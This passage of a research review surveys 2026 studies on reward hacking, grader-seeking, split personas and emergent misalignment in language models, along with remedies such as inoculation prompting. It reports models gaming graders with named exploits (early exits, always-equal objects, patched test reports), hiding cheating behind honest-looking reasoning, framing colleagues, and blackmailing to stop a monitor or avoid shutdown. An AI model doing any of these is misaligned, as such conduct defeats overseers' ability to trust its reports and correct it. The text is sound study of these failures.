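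The documents probably changed more than the intended belief. Both sets made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much. This makes any single percentage hard to interpret, but the comparison between checkpoints is more reliable because both received the same documents.

All four checkpoints also come from one training run and had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. Most of the tasks were short. In more complex ones, models sometimes failed to recall what they had learned from the documents, so a small gap could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that the method failed. The method also compares only the parties it names, so it could miss something that influences o3 more than the grader does, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

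### A general drive, separate personas or leftover habits

Højmark and colleagues argue that working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well in almost any environment, so more reinforcement learning should make models rely on it more. If this becomes a general drive for reward, changing a model's beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour, even on unfamiliar tasks, and good behaviour may lapse when the model thinks nobody is grading it. They acknowledge that the drive may be stronger in some settings than others. A model might think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

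Results from Anthropic give this view some support. Højmark and colleagues cite its finding that weakening Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Anthropic also found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training attempts, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. However, a model that is aware of a grader doesn't always obey it.

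nostalgebraist starts from the contrast between tests and everyday work. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, but nostalgebraist uses the model almost daily and can't recall seeing it cheat. A model that always chased a score would waste much of its time looking for graders that don't exist. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that models pursue reward flexibly when a task looks graded and behave differently when it doesn't. On this view, most of the bad behaviour that remains in everyday use consists of leftover habits that once earned reward and no longer serve any goal.

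If a model used a mannerism to win a user's approval, it would drop it once it learned that the user disliked it. nostalgebraist reports that Claude Fable 5 can explain exactly why its mannerisms annoy a particular user and then keep using them, as one would expect of a habit.

This evidence is mostly personal experience, and others, including one of the researchers behind the o3 studies, say they see cheating in everyday coding fairly regularly. nostalgebraist also describes an informal comparison that would be easy to repeat more rigorously. Claude models exploited gaps in an AI judge's rubric when they had to raise the judge's score, but produced much better work when they received the same rubric as a description of what nostalgebraist wanted, with no score.

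The August 2026 essay *RL creates split personas* proposes that a model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in a given context. A persona here includes beliefs as well as values, so the one for difficult coding tasks might assume it is in a simulation. Training in an environment that rewards cheating makes the model more willing to cheat in general, and especially in similar tasks. Training in other environments can cancel the general effect but leave much of the added willingness to cheat in similar tasks. The essay therefore predicts that alignment training may never make a model behave well everywhere if other environments keep rewarding bad behaviour.

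It offers no new experiments and doesn't claim to have ruled out the idea that models are trying to please graders. But it describes a case where the two explanations lead to different predictions. If training rewards one-word answers whenever a prompt contains the word "banana", a model that works by pleasing graders should come to believe that the grader likes one-word answers to those prompts. A model with separate personas could just behave differently after the word "banana", without any belief about a grader.

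The experiment on o3 is strong evidence against explaining everything as habit, because a fixed habit wouldn't reverse when the only difference was what the documents said. nostalgebraist accepts this for tasks that look graded. The experiment is less able to distinguish a general drive from separate personas, because most of its tasks resembled the coding work that models train on, and both explanations allow the model to follow the grader there. Repeating it in ordinary conversations would be more informative, since a general drive should still produce a clear gap there, while a persona limited to graded tasks should produce little or none.

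### Steering an open model towards automated grading

*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (2026), a follow-up to the essay on split personas, looks for personas by changing a model's internal activity. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one said a script would verify the answer and the other said a person would evaluate it. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen3.6-27B, a small model with downloadable weights. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it works steers it towards expecting a script, and subtracting it steers it towards expecting a person.

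When they steered it towards a script, the model more often chose a lethal action in a fictional workplace. In text adventure games, it killed and sought power more often, though it deceived other characters less. On a test of common misconceptions, it gave more answers it knew were false, sometimes reasoning that a quiz might mark the popular answer correct. When they steered it towards a person, it was more willing to give a good answer that would lose points under a flawed scoring rule.

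The researchers argue that beliefs about reward can't explain all of this, because there is no obvious reason why a script would reward killing. They suggest that the model may have adopted a frame of mind in which everything is a game to exploit. But a model that expects a script may also infer that the situation isn't real and nobody will be hurt. In preliminary results, steering towards a person made the model flatter users more and cheat more on impossible coding tasks, which doesn't fit a simple split between a good persona and a bad one.

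A reader who repeated the experiment pointed out that the prompts differed both in who would grade the answer and in whether the grade depended on an exact answer or on good overall quality. The reader separated these differences and steered the model gently with each. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from subtracting the difference and the second from adding it. A higher reward-hacking score means the model more strongly favoured a flawed scoring rule over a good answer.

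| Difference used for steering | Chose the lethal action | Reward-hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| Both together, as in the original | 54% / 88% | 13 / 23 |
| Person or machine | 72% / 72% | 12 / 23 |
| Overall quality or exact answer | 56% / 78% | 18 / 15 |
| Random change of the same size | 66% / 72% | 18 / 17 |

The lethal choices depended on whether the model expected to need an exact answer, while reward hacking depended on whether it expected the grader to be a machine. If automated grading had switched on a single ruthless persona, the two would probably have changed together. Results from stronger steering are harder to interpret, because at three times the strength even a random change cut the rate of lethal choices to 36%. The researchers also say that this model seldom reasons explicitly about a grader, so its behaviour may have a different cause from o3's.

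## Whether conduct learned in training carries over

The experiments on o3 mostly used coding tasks, much like the ones it had trained on. Developers can't build an environment for every situation a model will meet, so they also need to know how a habit learned in one environment affects behaviour in very different ones. Anthropic has reported that models which learn to cheat in training can become more prone to wider misconduct, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The term comes from earlier experiments in which models learned by imitation to write insecure code, then gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects.

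### Coding contests with three ways to cheat

In March 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, in which Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the effect with open models. They trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were programming-contest problems, filtered so that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them.

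The researchers left three holes in the grader. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to any answer, or alter the testing tool's report so that every test appeared to pass. In some runs, the researchers described these cheats in the prompt in plain English and asked the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the cheats, and didn't mention them in the prompt.

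All four models learned to cheat under most training settings with the prompt. With only the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat in both of their runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did. Because of a configuration mistake, some runs had both the documents and the prompt, and all four models learned to cheat in those runs.

Wider misconduct was much less consistent. In one test, the model is a trading assistant and finds out that the firm will expand its AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking securities rules. It can fabricate a violation to frame a colleague. In another, a new monitoring system is about to go into use, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to stop it. These are the rates of misconduct in the worst runs with the prompt, and in all the document runs where the model learned to cheat:

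| Model | Source of the cheats | Framed a colleague | Acted against the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 15% | 15% |

Two runs of the same model with the same training could differ by 26 points. On two further tests, in which the model answered questions and had no chance to act, none of these runs exceeded 7.5%. GPT-OSS 120B hardly changed in the runs with the prompt, and its overall rate of misconduct fell in the accidental runs.

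The misconduct may have had causes other than cheating. The documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B behave worse before any reinforcement learning. Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misconduct when it trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed, so its 65% is less clearly a result of cheating.

With a high penalty for drifting from the original model, models still learned to cheat, but unexpectedly, their written reasoning often described an honest attempt at the problem, and they showed less misconduct beyond the cheating itself. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model that cheats without mentioning it has mostly memorised a trick, though they compared only a few runs. Such a model might also hide its reasons in the misconduct tests, which would make misconduct harder to detect.

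### Cheating without wider misconduct

Three months later, Yudelson and Ivanov reported in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that their models cheated often but otherwise behaved much as before. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments, without documents or prompts about the cheats, so the models had to find them. In one environment, they varied the tests so that no single cheat would always work, but GPT-OSS found one that did by replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

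The cheating carried over to some unfamiliar tasks. The trained models cheated more often than the untrained ones on a chess test against the Stockfish engine, and on a task where they could speed up their work by using more processors than allowed. But they often tried one exploit and then stopped. In a maze task, the scoring function had a flaw that a model could discover by searching the computer for the function's file. The models seldom looked for the file, but when they found it, they exploited the flaw.

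Both models scored close to zero on six tests of wider misconduct, including the framing and monitoring scenarios, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test, as it had before training.

Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misconduct, since a model rewarded for breaking one moral rule might learn to break others. They took a model that had learned to cheat and continued its training with a prompt that called cheating profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable. The reward dropped for a while as the model obeyed, then recovered as it went back to cheating. Its results on the misconduct tests barely changed, and they never saw it mention the rule in its reasoning.

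EleutherAI had trouble getting models to cheat. It tracked cheating by comparing the rewards from an exploitable grader and a secure one. When it trained Qwen 3 models, the difference between the two rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of that difference came from genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable grader missed.

EleutherAI's imitation experiments suggest that inclination, more than ability, limited how far exploiting carried over to new kinds of exploit. It trained models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

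In their September paper *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reported a much clearer spread of misconduct. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it cheated on nearly every attempt by the end of 24 training steps. Its misconduct in the framing and monitoring scenarios and in conversations with an automated auditor rose at about the same time as its cheating. Misconduct did not rise this way in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

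### Which differences in setup could matter

| Study | Models | How they learned of the cheats | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompt, documents or both | Uneven, mostly in two tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 | Found them during training | Almost none |
| EleutherAI | Qwen 3 | Disguised hints in the problems | Not reported |
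| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | Clear |

Task difficulty probably explains part of why some models learned to cheat more easily than others, since cheats make up more of the rewarded attempts on hard tasks. Llama had little chance of passing incorrect tests honestly, and Golechha and colleagues saw more consistent cheating after switching to harder problems. EleutherAI's Qwen models, by contrast, were steadily earning more reward with little cheating.

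Whether training a model to cheat leads to wider misconduct may depend mostly on the model. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B to cheat, as did the Institute, and both studies found little or no wider misconduct. Most of the Institute's worst results came from Olmo models that had been through only basic instruction training, while OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS as a finished assistant. The two studies therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest.

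Yudelson and Ivanov doubt that the models are the main explanation, since both of the models they tested became broadly misaligned after imitating harmful examples. But a model that becomes misaligned through imitation might not do so through reinforcement learning, because imitation makes a model reproduce text it might never have written, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens things it already does.

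How a model finds out about a cheat could also affect what it learns from using it. A prompt or a set of documents presents several tricks as examples of one thing, reward hacking, which the model may associate with badly behaved AI. A model that finds a way to skip the tests by chance might learn only that trick. In the Institute's runs with the prompt, each cheat also broke an explicit instruction. Yudelson and Ivanov's moral prompt had no such effect, but they added it after the model had formed the habit. A model that saw the rule from the start might react differently.

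The two teams make nearly opposite guesses about how the variety of cheats affects a model. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise three cheats, but that a wide range would force it to learn a general habit of seeking rewards, which might change its character more. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied cheats may instead teach a model a collection of separate techniques, while a narrow set encourages it to see itself as a cheat. They trained on many different cheats and saw almost no wider misconduct. This counts against Golechha and colleagues' guess, but Yudelson and Ivanov also used different models and no documents, so variety may have had little to do with the result.

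Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time in the same model. The published record may also overrepresent successful attempts. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's report says that several private attempts to produce wider misconduct through reinforcement learning failed and were never published. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes another successful attempt, using open models. Reinforcement learning produced stronger misalignment there than imitation of a matched set of examples did. It worked only after a short warm-up stage, so some failures elsewhere may mean only that the training never got started.

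Some forms of cheating occur in ordinary work as well as in artificial tests. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce looked for models exaggerating their success or weakening checks on their work in real coding sessions. Transluce found severe cases in nearly 2% of the sessions. This doesn't establish that the models picked up these habits in training environments.

### Giving the model permission to cheat

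If wider misconduct depends on what a model concludes about itself when it cheats, a developer might prevent that misconduct without stopping the cheating. In inoculation prompting, the developer tries to do this by telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, for instance because its only goal is to pass the tests. The developer leaves this permission out of the prompt when the model goes into use. Researchers first developed the method for training by imitation and later applied it to reinforcement learning.

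If a model passes the calendar library's tests by editing them under an ordinary prompt, training rewards it for doing something the user wouldn't want. If the prompt allows any way of passing, the same edit follows the user's instructions. In Rogero's explanation, the method works because the model then trains only on cases where it does as it was told. Golechha and colleagues' account of emergent misalignment suggests a similar reason. They think a model moves from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", and with permission it no longer has reason to think it is doing bad things.

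*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers another explanation, in which the special prompt becomes the trigger for the bad behaviour. The behaviour doesn't appear in normal use because ordinary requests lack that trigger. This would be less reassuring than a change in what the model concludes about itself, because the behaviour could return whenever a request resembled the training prompt.

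The method worked well for Jose and Stastny. Llama still learned to cheat when the prompt permitted it, but its misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The Institute saw no clear benefit when it trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a ban on cheating to a request for it. The highest rates of framing and acting against the monitor came from runs with inoculation prompts. But the Institute ran each version only once. The runs also used a drift penalty that the team later linked to less misconduct, so there may have been little for the method to prevent.

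Jose and Stastny also tested whether a developer could give this permission in advance, so that later training wouldn't need a special prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to accept the idea, since it defended reward hacking in debates and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did.

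After this model learned to cheat, it behaved worse than cheating models that hadn't seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure where higher means worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, even though they portrayed reward hacking favourably. In a separate test, documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model hadn't associated with it before. Creating a new association was evidently easier than replacing an old one. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change the model.

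Inoculation prompting also leaves the flaw in the grader, so the model can keep earning rewards for cheating instead of practising the task. It can even speed up the cheating, which the Institute's model learned fastest when prompts encouraged it. Preventing a complex habit from spreading may require a prompt that describes that habit specifically.

The method may also hide misconduct from tests. *Conditional Misalignment*, an April 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues that Rogero cites, reports that common interventions can conceal emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model might behave well in a standard test and badly when a prompt resembles its training. Riché and Warncke, whose work is listed in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), raise a related problem with the experiments. A habit learned under one unusual prompt may weaken under any other prompt, whatever the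 first one said. Comparing inoculation with an equally unusual prompt that gives no permission would help separate the effect of the permission from the effect of changing the prompt.

### Safety training with tools that serve no purpose

Good conduct can also fail to carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's environments for teaching harmless behaviour were chats without tools. The models behaved well in ordinary conversation but less reliably as agents that could read email and take actions.

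The researchers kept the users' harmful requests from these chats and added descriptions of tools to the prompts. They also made the system prompts longer and more varied, sometimes adding a story about why helping would be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person always took part in the conversation, so the new environments still looked very different from the tests. In the tests, the model worked on its own and had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

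An early version of Claude Sonnet 4 improved faster on these tests when its training included the new environments alongside the old ones. The size of the benefit is unclear because Kutasov and colleagues first call the reduction in misconduct substantial, later call the improvement "small but significant", and plot it without stating a percentage. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

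One explanation is that the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation. In a dramatic scenario, it may continue the story as a science-fiction author would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding tools to some safety-training examples may work because the model no longer learns that the rules apply only in plain chats.

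A more obvious remedy is to train on scenarios like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with imitation, which was quicker to experiment with than reinforcement learning, and compared it with a very different set of examples. In the second set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of test:

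| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in test-like scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of the right action helped little, even though every example showed the model declining an opportunity for misconduct much like those in the tests. Examples that explained the action helped far more. Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, but only when Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the rate of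 misconduct was 19%.

The model trained on advice also did best in a separate automated audit, whereas training on test-like scenarios lowered the test scores without reducing misconduct in the audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Training directly on a test can therefore leave a developer worse informed, because the test no longer detects a problem that still exists.

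Anthropic also had some success with documents. In one experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of similar training tended to disappear after reasoning training and didn't extend to realistic chat and agent tests. Anthropic's later training may explain part of the difference, since it rewarded good conduct and so reinforced what the documents had taught.

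Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is still researching how training generalises. In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's methods are increasingly needed to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The May experiments had already shown limits to how far Claude's training generalised, including the effect of the AI's name. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself.

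Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the methods that carried over best, constitutional documents and ethical advice, would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They say developers also need rewards that are consistent with the conduct they want.
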